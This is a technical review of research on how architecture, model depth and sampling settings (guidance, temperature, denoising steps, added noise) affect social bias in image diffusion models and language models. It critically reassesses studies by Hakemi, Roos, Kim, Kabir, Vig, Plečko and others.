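Measured diversity rose by 27% between two and six blocks, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If different starting points ended up in fewer, wider valleys, the faces should become more alike, as they do when a GAN's output is truncated. Hakemi and colleagues attribute the increase to shallow models settling on a small number of memorised images, while deep ones blend many. But a blend is still a single image, and merging valleys leaves fewer places for the descent to end.

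The two results can both be true because LPIPS does not measure how evenly groups appear. A set with fewer men can contain more varied backgrounds, poses and lighting. The score may also rise because some images are distorted. A developer who checked only the diversity score would have picked the model that lost the most men.

Hakemi and colleagues generated ten pairs of faces by giving a four-block and a six-block model the same starting noise. In two pairs, the deeper model replaced a member of a minority group with a member of a majority group. A blond man became a man with darker hair, and another man became a woman. With only ten pairs, the comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it.

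Blond men would have been a better test of the theory, which predicts the largest relative losses for the smallest groups. Hakemi and colleagues left them out of the results because they thought a meaningful measurement would take millions of images. But blond men make up 0.86% of CelebA, so if a generator matched that proportion, 10,000 faces should include about 86 of them, with a standard error of about nine. A fall by half would be easy to detect. Labelling is the greater difficulty, because if software wrongly classified 1% of the other faces as blond men, the errors would outnumber the real blond men.

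### Would it hold for large image generators?

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that large networks do not always amplify bias this much. Their large diffusion model was also a U-Net trained on CelebA without prompts. At the best point in training, its shift averaged 0.71 points across 14 clear-cut attributes, including whether a face was male. Even if the other 13 had matched the data perfectly, the share of men would have been off by 9.9 points, less than in the six-block model.

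Zhang and colleagues varied the width but not the depth of their networks, and the wider network stayed closer to its data. Whether a bigger network is more faithful to its data may therefore depend on where the extra parameters go. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, found that Stable Diffusion gave people of a given racial or ethnic identity unusually uniform skin tones. They consider this important partly because users prefer SDXL, the largest version they studied. But the versions also differ in their training data and text encoders, so the finding cannot be attributed to size or depth.

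When Seshadri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with training captions that left out gender, the model amplified the gender skew by an average of only 2.05 points. A larger increase would be expected if the depth of its U-Net had the effect seen in the six-block face model. However, the average can hide amplification for individual captions, and a prompt may determine much of the image content that would otherwise depend on the model alone.

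Hakemi and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly. As they bypassed more of its middle block, the pictures for "an actress", "a queen" and "a woman" became increasingly alike. They interpret this as a return to a few memorised images, though removing part of a trained network could also weaken its response to the prompt. Their theory implies that the bypass should bring the proportions of different groups closer to those in the training data, but they didn't count the groups. Instead, they used a gradual version of the bypass to improve image quality, and viewers preferred its pictures to ordinary SDXL output 84.63% of the time.

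Many newer generators have transformer backbones, which usually keep the same number of image patches from one layer to the next. Adding layers to such a network doesn't shrink the image any further, so the results for encoding blocks may not apply. They may not apply to language models either, where the effect of depth needs separate tests.

Even among U-Nets, a single sampler setting may suit one depth better than another. Roos and colleagues found that such settings have an effect, so a fair comparison of depths would have to cover several settings.

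## How sampling settings change the bias of one trained image model

The bias in a trained diffusion model's output depends on the sampler as well as the model's weights. Roos and colleagues measured the sampler's effect by keeping each model's weights fixed while varying the strength of guidance, the number of denoising steps and the random noise that some samplers add during denoising.

Their measure, ρ, is the share of images that match a stereotype chosen in advance. For N images of one class,

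$$\rho_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)$$

where f is 1 if the image matches and 0 if it does not. The baseline is the same share in the training data.

The simplest dataset, Biased MNIST, consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has a usual background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, and in the main experiments 90% of the digits appear on their usual colour. BFFHQ contains faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. The researchers trained their own models on these two datasets. They also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and had another model, LLaVA, judge whether each person was a man. The lawyer images have no baseline, so those results can show a change in bias but not amplification.

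The baseline for BFFHQ is uncertain too. The stereotypical share is 95% in the paper's description and its plot of denoising steps, but 99.5% in its plots of guidance. Both versions of the dataset exist. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) used one with 0.5% exceptions to the stereotype, and *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) lists one training set with 90 exceptions in 18,000 images and another with 900. Roos and colleagues probably used both versions and described only one. An output share of 97% would be amplification against the 95% baseline but reduction against the 99.5% baseline.

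### How guidance sharpens a split

At each denoising step, the network estimates a direction, called the score, in which the noisy image x becomes more probable. For guidance, the sampler needs two estimates, one with the prompt or label y and one with a blank prompt ∅. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{s}(x;y) = s(x;y) + w\,\big[s(x;y) - s(x;\varnothing)\big]$$

At w = 0 there is no guidance. Other papers, including the one by Kim and colleagues, use a scale where 1 means no guidance, so Stable Diffusion 1.5's default of 7.5 on that scale is a w of 6.5.

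The score is the slope of the logarithm of a probability, so multiplying it by a number corresponds to raising the probability to a power. The guided score therefore points towards images that are likely under

$$\frac{p(x|y)^{1+w}}{p(x)^{w}}$$

Suppose the model draws 70% men and 30% women for a prompt, and equal numbers of each for a blank prompt, so the denominator cancels out. At w = 1, the sampler squares the two shares to get 0.49 and 0.09, then divides each by their sum, which gives about 84% men and 16% women. At w = 3, it raises the shares to the fourth power, and the split becomes about 97% men and 3% women.

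Temperature in a language model follows the same arithmetic. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore also turns a 70–30 split into 84–16, and 0.25 turns it into 97–3.

For images the arithmetic is only approximate. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows that guided sampling does not draw from the sharpened distribution, because following the sharpened direction at every noise level differs from sharpening the finished images. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified case exactly, where the prompted images form several clusters at equal distances from a centre and the unprompted images form a single cluster of the same width at the centre. The last column of the table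 shows their solution for two well-separated clusters on a line, one with 70% of the images and the other with 30%.

| Guidance w | Equivalent temperature | Majority after exact sharpening | Majority after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 97% | 85% |

In this example, guidance raises the majority's share by about half as much as exact sharpening does. It also pushes the clusters further from the centre, which exaggerates their distinctive features, and concentrates the output around the image that the model would make from a starting noise of zero. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this concentration has a limit, and they find both the exaggeration and the concentration in large pretrained image models.

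### When guidance works against the majority

The denominator rarely cancels in practice, because images generated from a blank prompt are also skewed. Kim and colleagues compared the share of women at low and high guidance for 25 occupations and four prompt wordings. Raising guidance left the share about the same when it started at 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, rather than at the 50% expected if blank-prompt images were evenly split. They infer that blank-prompt images in these models show more women than men. Guidance pushes away from the blank-prompt average, so on their account it pushes towards men.

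Under the idealised formula, if a prompt gives 55% women and the blank prompt gives 61%, guidance at w = 3 would reduce the share of women to 37%, turning the majority into a minority. This helps to explain why stronger guidance in FLUX.2 increased the real-world majority's share in 96.2% of the tests on male-dominated occupations, but in only 39.6% of those on female-dominated ones. When Kim and colleagues shifted the blank prompt towards men, the balance point in FLUX.2 moved from 63% to 50%, which is good evidence for their explanation.

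Roos and colleagues saw something similar with the ten digits. At a guidance of 12, the usual colours of the digits 0 to 5 became more common, but those of 6 to 8 became rarer, and grey, the usual colour of 9, disappeared. Grey is close to the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes images away from that average. The result counts against one of the paper's hypotheses, that guidance amplifies bias by pulling images towards the average of their class. The average 9 is roughly grey, so such a pull would have made grey more common.

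The researchers therefore tested guidance on a version with only two digits, whose colours, red and green, are equally far from the average. The stereotypical share rose with guidance on both this version and BFFHQ, from below the dataset's level when guidance was weak to above it when guidance was strong. But the stereotypical share in the BFFHQ dataset is already 99.5%, so amplification there cannot exceed half a percentage point.

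The two-digit result is odd if guidance only sharpens finished images. By Bayes' rule, the sharpened distribution is proportional to

$$p(x|y)\,p(y|x)^{w}$$

so guidance favours images from which the label is easy to guess. A finished 0 is recognisable on any background, which gives guidance no reason to prefer red. But early in denoising the picture is a blur, and its colour may be the only clue. If the digits are equally common and 90% of each have their usual colour, a red blur is a 0 with a probability of 90% and a green blur with a probability of 10%. Exact sharpening at that stage with w = 1 would raise the odds of red from 9 to 81, or from 90% to 98.8%. An easy clue would again cause the amplification, as it did in the classifiers that could tell inverted images from ordinary ones.

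An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this account. They generated images of smiling celebrities using an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the model towards a label. The share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points between no guidance and the strongest setting. They then retrained the classifier so that its confidence in "smiling" had a similar distribution for men and women, and the variation fell to 3.5 points. For blond hair, which is much more strongly associated with women, the variation fell from 39.2 to 12.4 points.

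### Temperature in generated text

Che and colleagues tested how temperature affects the stories written by the diffusion language model LLaDA. They compared the share of women among the protagonists with the probability the model gave to a female protagonist, and fitted a line to the log-odds of the two. A slope of 1 means the stories match the model's probabilities, and a higher slope means they exaggerate them. When the choice of which blank to fill did not depend on the word drawn for it, the slope fell roughly in proportion to 1/T as the temperature T rose, as expected mathematically. It reached 1 only at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, where the writing deteriorated. With LLaDA's default rule, which favours high-probability words, the slope stayed above 1.4 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3.

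Bias sometimes rises with temperature. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, found that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Sharpening at low temperature would explain this if the models usually rejected the statements, because a higher temperature moves the probability of the less likely answer, here agreement, closer to 50%. Bias in freely generated text did not rise or fall steadily with temperature.

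*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that temperature and related settings could change the size and direction of the bias measured in GPT-2. Always choosing the most likely word gave disproportionately high bias ratios, although the researchers generated only one text per prompt at that setting.

### More steps, fewer female lawyers

Roos and colleagues generated images of lawyers with between 6 and 250 denoising steps, using a sampler that added no noise after the start. The share of men tended to rise with the number of steps, varying from 94.9% to 98.7%. The share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. A score for image quality rose at first but soon levelled off, while the share of men kept rising.

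Sampling error cannot explain the difference. Roos and colleagues used 5,990 images at 6 steps and 673 at 250 steps, and even in the smaller sample the standard error is about 0.4 points. Labelling errors are harder to rule out. Images made in very few steps can be unclear, and if LLaVA mislabelled 3.9% of them, a true share of 98.7% men would appear as 94.9%. The researchers kept only images with a single, clearly visible face, and found that LLaVA's gender labels remained reliable when they added noise to BFFHQ photographs. The share of men also kept rising after image quality had levelled off, which suggests that the effect is real.

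The models trained on digits behaved differently. The number of steps barely changed their bias unless noise was added, in which case the stereotypical share rose with the number of steps, from below the dataset's level to above it. On BFFHQ, also with added noise, the share stayed between about 93% and 96%, so high step counts amplified bias only if the baseline is 95%.

The paper suggests that a sampler taking a few large steps makes numerical errors early on, which push images towards rarer outcomes, and that later steps repair the image without undoing this shift. This could be true of Stable Diffusion, but it does not fit the digit models sampled without noise, where large steps should cause the same kind of error but the bias barely changed. Guidance might explain the difference, since errors could grow when the sampler exaggerates the network's estimates. However, the paper does not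 report a guidance scale for the lawyer images, and nobody has tested guidance and large steps together.

### Why added noise increases bias

Some samplers add fresh noise before a denoising step and then remove it together with the old noise. The digit models' output became more stereotypical as Roos and colleagues added more of this noise, although they had expected more rare images. They called the result surprising in a 2026 conference talk, but the paper's appendix still suggests that early noise can help reduce bias.

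In these samplers, the noise level falls from 80 at the start to 0 in the finished image. Fresh noise had almost no effect on bias when added at levels above 40 or below 5. The researchers attribute this to the background colour being undecided at the high levels and already settled at the low ones. They could guess the final colour of most partly denoised digits once the noise level had fallen to about 15, which is between those two limits. They did not repeat this check on faces or lawyers, whose features may appear at other levels.

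To explain the direction of the effect, Roos and colleagues suggest that noise makes an image jump between denoising paths, and that a jump is more likely to lead to a stereotypical path because most paths are stereotypical. That is not enough to cause amplification. Suppose 90% of the paths lead to the usual colour and each jump lands on a random path. An image on a minority path then has a 90% chance of moving to a majority path, and an image on a majority path has a 10% chance of moving the other way. But nine times as many images start on majority paths, so the moves cancel out and the share of images with the usual colour stays at 90%. The share would rise only if images on minority paths switched more than nine times as often as the others, and the paper gives no reason why they should.

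Pfrommer and colleagues restate a standard result that, in theory, a sampler can add any amount of noise and still draw from the same distribution, provided that the scores are exact and the steps are small enough. The effect of added noise must therefore come from errors in the scores or from steps that are too large. Step size seems an unlikely source, at least in noise-free sampling of digits, where changing the number of steps made little difference. Errors in the network's score estimates are more plausible, because fresh noise moves the image to places where those estimates may be wrong in a different way.

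### Which setting shows what the model learned?

Roos and colleagues propose that the distribution a model "really" learned is the one obtained by solving the noise-free denoising equation exactly, which a very large number of steps would approximate. For the lawyers, that distribution would correspond to the most skewed results in the experiment.

The digit experiments suggest that a trained model may not have a single level of bias. If the network has learned one consistent distribution, sampling with and without noise should give the same proportions when many steps are used, but the proportions differed. Sampling without noise is a reasonable convention and is repeatable, but its result is no more "real" than the result with noise. Guidance complicates the matter further because it is designed to depart from the learned distribution.

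Language models offer a clearer reference point because sampling from an ordinary one at a temperature of 1 follows its token probabilities exactly. For diffusion language models, Che and colleagues tested consistency by filling in the blanks in two orders, using methods that should give the same result if the model's probabilities are consistent. The shares of female protagonists agreed, so LLaDA's default sampler can meaningfully be said to distort what the model learned. In one example, the model gave a 66% probability to a female manager, but the default sampler produced one in 21% of the stories.

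### Reducing bias without retraining

Changing the sampler takes little effort, and the lawyer results suggest that a developer could reduce the bias slightly by not adding steps after image quality levels off. At 50 steps, a common setting, 98% of the lawyers were men, compared with about 95% at the least skewed setting. Roos and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting these settings cannot remove the bias completely.

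Correcting the guidance itself achieves more. Kim and colleagues adjusted the blank prompt separately for each occupation, moving its encoding towards "male" or "female" until the share of women was about the same at the lowest and highest guidance scales. In FLUX.2, this roughly halved the average variation between scales, from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and barely changed how well the pictures matched their prompts. The method stabilises the model's existing skew, so the largest departure from an even split still averaged 36 points, equivalent to 86% of pictures showing one gender.

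*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested the same correction on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the lawyer prompt. CLIP scored how masculine each person looked, from 0 to 1. Across guidance scales, the largest gap between the average score and 0.5 was 0.37–0.47 before the correction and 0.16–0.26 after it. For librarians, whom the model mostly drew as women, the gap shrank only from 0.41–0.51 to 0.34–0.44. The researchers estimated these gaps with a small transformer trained to imitate how the score changes during denoising. It was 19 times faster than generating the images, and in 18 of 24 tests its results differed from the real model's by no more than resampling would.

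### Comparing models under different settings

Retraining a model to be fair at one guidance scale does not make it fair at others. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for gender balance at a scale of 7.5. The share of women in its images still varied by an average of 19.3 points per occupation between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, which a test at 7.5 alone would not have shown. A debiasing method can also look more effective than it is if researchers compare it with an original model sampled at an unusually biased setting.

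The same problem affects comparisons between architectures at default settings, because the default guidance scale is 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. Even the same scale would affect the two models differently, because each model's output for a blank prompt has its own skew.

Researchers could compare models more fairly, whether whole generators or face networks of different depths, by measuring each model's bias and image quality over a range of settings. They could then compare the models at equal quality and check whether the same one is more biased across the range. If the more biased model changes with the settings, the results do not support a general claim that one architecture is more biased than the other.

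## Bias in small language models and in their parts

Sampler settings complicate comparisons between image models. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities before the sampler draws a word. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) did this in *From n-gram to Attention* to test whether architecture affects bias. They trained 243 small language models on Wikipedia text: 81 n-gram models, which count sequences of words, and 162 transformers.

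### Counting words and scoring stereotypes

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. After "The nurse said that", a 2-gram model uses only "that", so it gives "she" the same probability whether the speaker is a nurse or a mechanic. A 4-gram model uses "nurse said that" and can connect the pronoun to the job. But most long sequences never occur in the training text, so the model needs a rule, called smoothing, that gives them some probability. Laplace smoothing adds one to every count:

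$$P(w\,|\,c) = \frac{C(c,w) + 1}{C(c) + V}$$

Here C(c,w) is the number of times word w follows context c in the training text, C(c) is the number of times c occurs, and V is the vocabulary size. A more refined method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, falls back on shorter sequences when a long one is rare.

Kabir and colleagues used n-grams of two, four and six words with three kinds of smoothing. Their transformers had 2, 4 or 6 layers, with 4, 8 or 16 attention heads per layer. Attention heads work in parallel, and each can learn to link words in a different way. Half of the transformers used ordinary attention and half used a sparse version, which ignores some words.

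The researchers trained each model on about 1.5 million sentences from a 2018, 2020 or 2024 copy of Wikipedia. They added none, a third or all of a set of 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o, such as "Wealthy people don't care about the struggles of others." The full set made up only 0.07% of the data.

The researchers tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs about race, gender, religion and six other categories. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other changes a few words to remove or weaken it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 0.5 is neutral. A model that chose at random would typically score within about 0.013 of 0.5. The score doesn't reflect how strong each preference is. It also has no baseline in the training data, so it measures bias but not bias amplification.

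### Depth, heads and sparse attention

Neither the number of layers nor the number of heads had a significant relationship with the transformers' scores (rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.28). This null result is useful, especially since Hakemi and colleagues found that depth had a large effect in face generators, but it does not rule out a modest effect. Each correlation is based on 27 models, so only a correlation stronger than about 0.38 would have been significant. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of settings, so the results include chance differences between training runs.

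The type of attention seemed to matter more. Scores differed from 0.5 by an average of 0.027 with sparse attention and 0.054 with ordinary attention. However, Kabir and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of sparse attention. In the main text, it uses a formula called sparsemax, which can reduce weak links between words to exactly zero. In the appendix, it restricts each word to a window of two tokens around it. A network with such a narrow window can connect distant words only through several layers, so a neutral score might mean that it failed to connect a group with a trait.

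The n-gram models' scores seemed to depend heavily on context length. With Laplace smoothing and no added stereotypes, the average score fell from 0.506 for 2-grams to 0.406 for 4-grams and 0.257 for 6-grams. With Kneser-Ney smoothing, the average stayed between 0.488 and 0.498. Kabir and colleagues conclude that Kneser-Ney smoothing reduces bias.

A simpler explanation for the low scores is that the scoring formula counts a tie as a preference for the less stereotyped sentence. Under Laplace smoothing, every word that follows an unseen context has a probability of exactly 1/V. In a 6-gram model, nearly all the five-word contexts that include the changed word will be unseen, so two sentences of equal length will often tie. If just under half of the pairs tied and the model split the rest evenly, the score would be about 0.26. Kneser-Ney smoothing breaks most ties by using shorter sequences.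 The low scores therefore probably come from a lack of data for long sequences, not from a preference against stereotypes.

### A thousand stereotyped sentences

The added stereotypes affected the two kinds of model very differently. The last row of the table shows a follow-up test with larger transformers based on the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

| Models | No added stereotypes | A third of them | All 1,000 |
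|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 0.423 | 0.424 | 0.428 |
| Transformers, ordinary attention | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.482 |
| Transformers, sparse attention | 0.469 | 0.514 | 0.495 |
| Larger GPT-2 models | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.491 |

The n-gram models with Kneser-Ney smoothing also changed by less than 0.005, so ties cannot fully explain why the n-gram models barely changed. A plausible reason is that an n-gram model learns only the exact word sequences in the added sentences, while a transformer can apply what it learns from them to similar sentences.

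But the rise in the transformers' scores is weak evidence that they amplify stereotypes. With ordinary attention, the scores started well below 0.5, so the added stereotypes moved them closer to neutral. Most of the rise also came from models trained on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, whose average score rose from 0.34 to 0.48 when Kabir and colleagues added all 1,000 sentences. The average rose from 0.45 to 0.48 for the 2024 copy and stayed at 0.47 for the 2020 copy.

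The average for the larger GPT-2 models fell slightly as Kabir and colleagues added stereotypes, while the average for comparable small transformers rose from 0.433 to 0.524. They suggest that greater capacity makes a model more robust to biased data. Even these larger models had only 12–14 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

In another experiment, scores stayed below 0.5 even though half of the 2,000 training sentences were stereotypes. Scores exceeded 0.5 only when the training set combined the same 1,000 stereotypes with 1.5 million ordinary sentences. A model apparently has to learn a good deal of English before it can show a preference on this test, so the score partly measures language ability.

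The choice of Wikipedia copy made a bigger difference than any feature of the transformers' design. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to changes in society and in Wikipedia over time. But the three copies came from different compilers, and their average sentence lengths were 22, 29 and 15 words, so differences in how the compilers prepared the text could also be responsible.

### What CrowS-Pairs can miss

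Sexual orientation had the highest scores of the nine categories in every type of model, and nationality had the lowest. Kabir and colleagues describe sexual orientation as the most strongly amplified bias, although its lead over gender was not statistically significant in the n-gram models. Sexual orientation has only 84 sentence pairs, so a different selection of sentences could easily shift its score by 0.05.

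Word frequency may explain part of the result. In one pair of sentences, a man goes to Miami to meet men at night clubs, and one sentence calls him gay while the other calls him straight. The score compares the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words "gay" and "straight". Writers rarely mention that someone is straight, so a model could prefer the sentence with "gay" whatever the man was doing.

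Other pairs differ in more than the group they mention. The counterpart of "Women don't know how to drive" is "Men know how to drive", which is shorter. Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, so a model may favour the second sentence because of its length. Another pair contrasts a man's autism with his kindness, which is not a comparison between groups. Flaws like these can raise or lower a score, and a score of 0.5 does not guarantee that a model is free of stereotypes.

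### Following "nurse" through GPT-2

Comparing whole networks doesn't show which parts produce a bias, so Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, altered parts of GPT-2 while it processed a sentence. Their method, causal mediation analysis, comes from fields such as medicine. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug can affect their health directly or through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word in the sentence corresponds to changing the treatment, and the part under study corresponds to the aspirin.

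After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93$$

To find the indirect effect of one part, the researchers leave "nurse" in the sentence but set that part to the value it has when the word is "man". If "he" becomes more likely, the part carries information about gender to the pronoun. To find the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but keep the part at its value for "nurse".

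To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from Winobias, a test of how models interpret pronouns. One sentence begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and can continue with "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests that "she" is the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the relative probability of the two continuations shifted.

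In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. In the nurse sentences, changing 4% of the neurons (the individual numbers in the network's internal representation) matched the effect of changing them all. More than half of these neurons were in the first hidden layer or in the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word when it enters the network. These results somewhat overstate how concentrated the effect is, because many of the remaining parts partly cancelled it.

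The neurons also had a much larger effect together than separately. In the small version, their individual effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, though part of it comes from measuring bias as a ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 50.

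The architecture lets information about gender move through the model, but the model learns the bias found in particular heads during training. An untrained copy of the small version, with the same layers and heads but random weights, had a total effect of only 0.12 on the sentences about professions, compared with 112.3 after training.

### Larger and distilled versions

Vig and colleagues also compared GPT-2 models of five sizes. The smallest is a distilled model, which was trained to imitate the output of a larger one.

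| Version | Parameters (millions) | Effect on Winobias | Effect on professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 116.0 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 96.9 |
| Extra large | 1,558 | 1.05 | 225.2 |

The effect on Winobias mostly grew with model size. This result excludes sentences with negative or very small effects, but including them gave a similar trend. On the professions, the effect did not grow steadily with size, although it was by far the strongest in the largest model. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate their training text more accurately and so absorb more of its bias.

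A larger effect can also reflect better language skills. If a bigger model doubled the ratio for "man" from 13.1 to 26.2 and left the ratio for "nurse" unchanged, the total effect would roughly double, even though the stereotype about nurses had not changed. On Winobias, a model that cannot tell whom a pronoun refers to will show little effect, whatever it has learned about nurses and farmers. The results show that larger models make more use of gender, which is a form of feature sensitivity, but they do not show that the models are more biased than their data.

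The evidence on distillation is mixed. The survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) cites a study that found more bias in distilled models than in the originals. In the GPT-2 comparison, the distilled model had about half the small version's effect on Winobias but a 17% larger effect on professions. The distilled model also has six layers instead of twelve, so distillation, depth or both could explain the differences.

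The survey describes a case from machine translation in which systems that were more sensitive to gender were less biased. Systems with a separate network for each language were less biased than systems that shared one network across languages, because they kept more information about gender. A system that retains the gender stated in a sentence has less need to infer it from the person's occupation.

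### Attention heads in other transformers

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, looked for biased heads in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, as well as in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They started with a test called SEAT, which measures whether words such as "emotional" lie closer to words for women than to words for men in a model's internal representation. They then multiplied the output of each head by a number m, normally 1, and calculated how sensitive the test result was to it:

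$$b = \frac{\partial\,|\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m}$$

A positive b means that weakening the head slightly would reduce the association. In both BERT and GPT-2 small, most of the 144 heads had values near zero, and a few had much higher ones. Switching off a small set of the most biased heads reportedly reduced bias with little damage to the model's language ability.

A different measure supports this result. If a head has learned the stereotype that women are emotional, it should link "women" and "emotional" more strongly in "women are emotional" than it links "men" and "emotional" in "men are emotional". Across a large collection of sentences, changing the gender altered these links significantly more in heads with positive values than in heads with negative ones. This makes it less likely that the biased heads are just a product of SEAT, although it doesn't measure how much they affect generated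 text.

The biased heads appeared in every layer, whereas the strongest heads in the WinoBias test were in the middle layers. One test concerns associations between words and the other concerns pronouns, so switching off the heads responsible for one kind of bias might leave the other intact.

Yang and colleagues also found less bias in LLaMA-2-Chat than in the original LLaMA-2. The chat version has the same architecture but was trained further using human feedback, so the difference must come from that training. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) makes a related distinction between bias a model learns from its original training text and bias it acquires during later training for a particular task.

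### Mamba and transformers

Mamba, which works without attention, stores what it has read in a list of numbers of fixed length, called its state, and updates the state with each token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here x_t is the new token and h_t is the updated state. A_t determines how much of the old state to keep, and B_t determines how much of the new token to add. Both depend on the token, so the model can learn to keep "nurse" and discard "the". A transformer doesn't have this memory limit, because attention gives it access to every earlier token.

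Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) developed MambaLRP, a method for tracing Mamba's predictions back to individual words. They trained two Mamba models to identify people's medical occupations from short biographies, then counted gendered words among the five most important tokens in each biography. For nurses, the share was 5.8% in a model with 130 million parameters and 4.2% in one with 1.4 billion. An earlier study of transformers found 24% for GPT-2, 11% for T5 and 6% for RoBERTa. For surgeons, the shares were below 1% in both Mamba models, 1% in RoBERTa and 14% in GPT-2.

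This is weak evidence that Mamba's architecture makes it less sensitive to gender. RoBERTa's share for nurses was almost the same as the smaller Mamba model's and only a quarter of GPT-2's, so the transformers differed more from one another than RoBERTa did from Mamba. The models also had different pretraining text. The study tested them as classifiers, so the results do not show how often Mamba would write "she" in a story about a nurse.

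In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the inner workings of a small Mamba model and GPT-2. Sensitivity to what they call bias inputs was concentrated in a tightly connected cluster in Mamba and spread across weakly connected parts in GPT-2. Small disturbances to the internal representation also changed Mamba's output more than GPT-2's (average sensitivity of 75.7 versus 17.6).

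Mohan and colleagues found that bias is spread out in GPT-2, while Vig and colleagues had found that ten heads carry most of its gender effect. Both may be right, because Mohan and colleagues measured how strongly groups of activations respond to an input, and Vig and colleagues measured how the prediction changes when a head is changed. Many parts of a network can respond to a word without affecting which pronoun comes next. If bias is more concentrated in Mamba, it might be easier to remove, but there isn't necessarily less of it. Mohan and colleagues were mainly trying to improve Mamba's performance, and their comparison of bias inputs consists of two heat maps.

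### When a language model replaces the real world

Most of these tests change a single word or compare two sentences. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Drago Plečko measures how differences between groups change when a language model supplies facts about people that would otherwise come from real life.

One of his examples uses a US survey of drug use to compare white people with Black and Hispanic people. He divides the gap in monthly marijuana use into three parts. The direct effect is the gap that remains between people of the same age, sex, education and income. The indirect effect comes from group differences in education and income. The spurious effect comes from differences in age and sex, which are associated with race in the survey but not caused by it.

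He then replaces the real data in stages. First, the language model receives a real person's details and supplies only the answer about marijuana. Next, it receives only race, sex and age, and writes a story that mentions the person's education, income and marijuana use. In the last stage, it generates all of the person's details. A second language model extracts the facts from each story.

Plečko applied this method to ten models and three surveys, using 8,192 people from each survey. The other two surveys covered diabetes by race and income by sex. Each model has 27 results, one for each of three effects at three stages in three surveys. An effect counts as amplified if it is larger than in the real data and in the same direction, dampened if it is smaller, and reversed if its direction changes.

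| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

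Averaged over the ten models, 33% of the effects were amplified, 47% dampened and 20% reversed. (The paper describes the percentages as covering only effects that disadvantage women or minorities, but they all correspond to whole numbers out of 27, so they probably cover every effect.)

Some of the reversals were large. In the drug survey, minority respondents were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana than otherwise similar white respondents (the direct effect). When Gemma 3 27B supplied education, income and marijuana use, they were 4.3 points more likely to use it. The overall gap, which is the sum of the three effects, went from 1.8 points lower use among minority respondents to 10.6 points higher. In the diabetes survey, the overall rate was 3.2 points higher for minority respondents, but it was 9.7 points lower when Qwen 3.5 27B invented the people. Such a reversal could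 be harmful if it led someone to underestimate a patient's risk.

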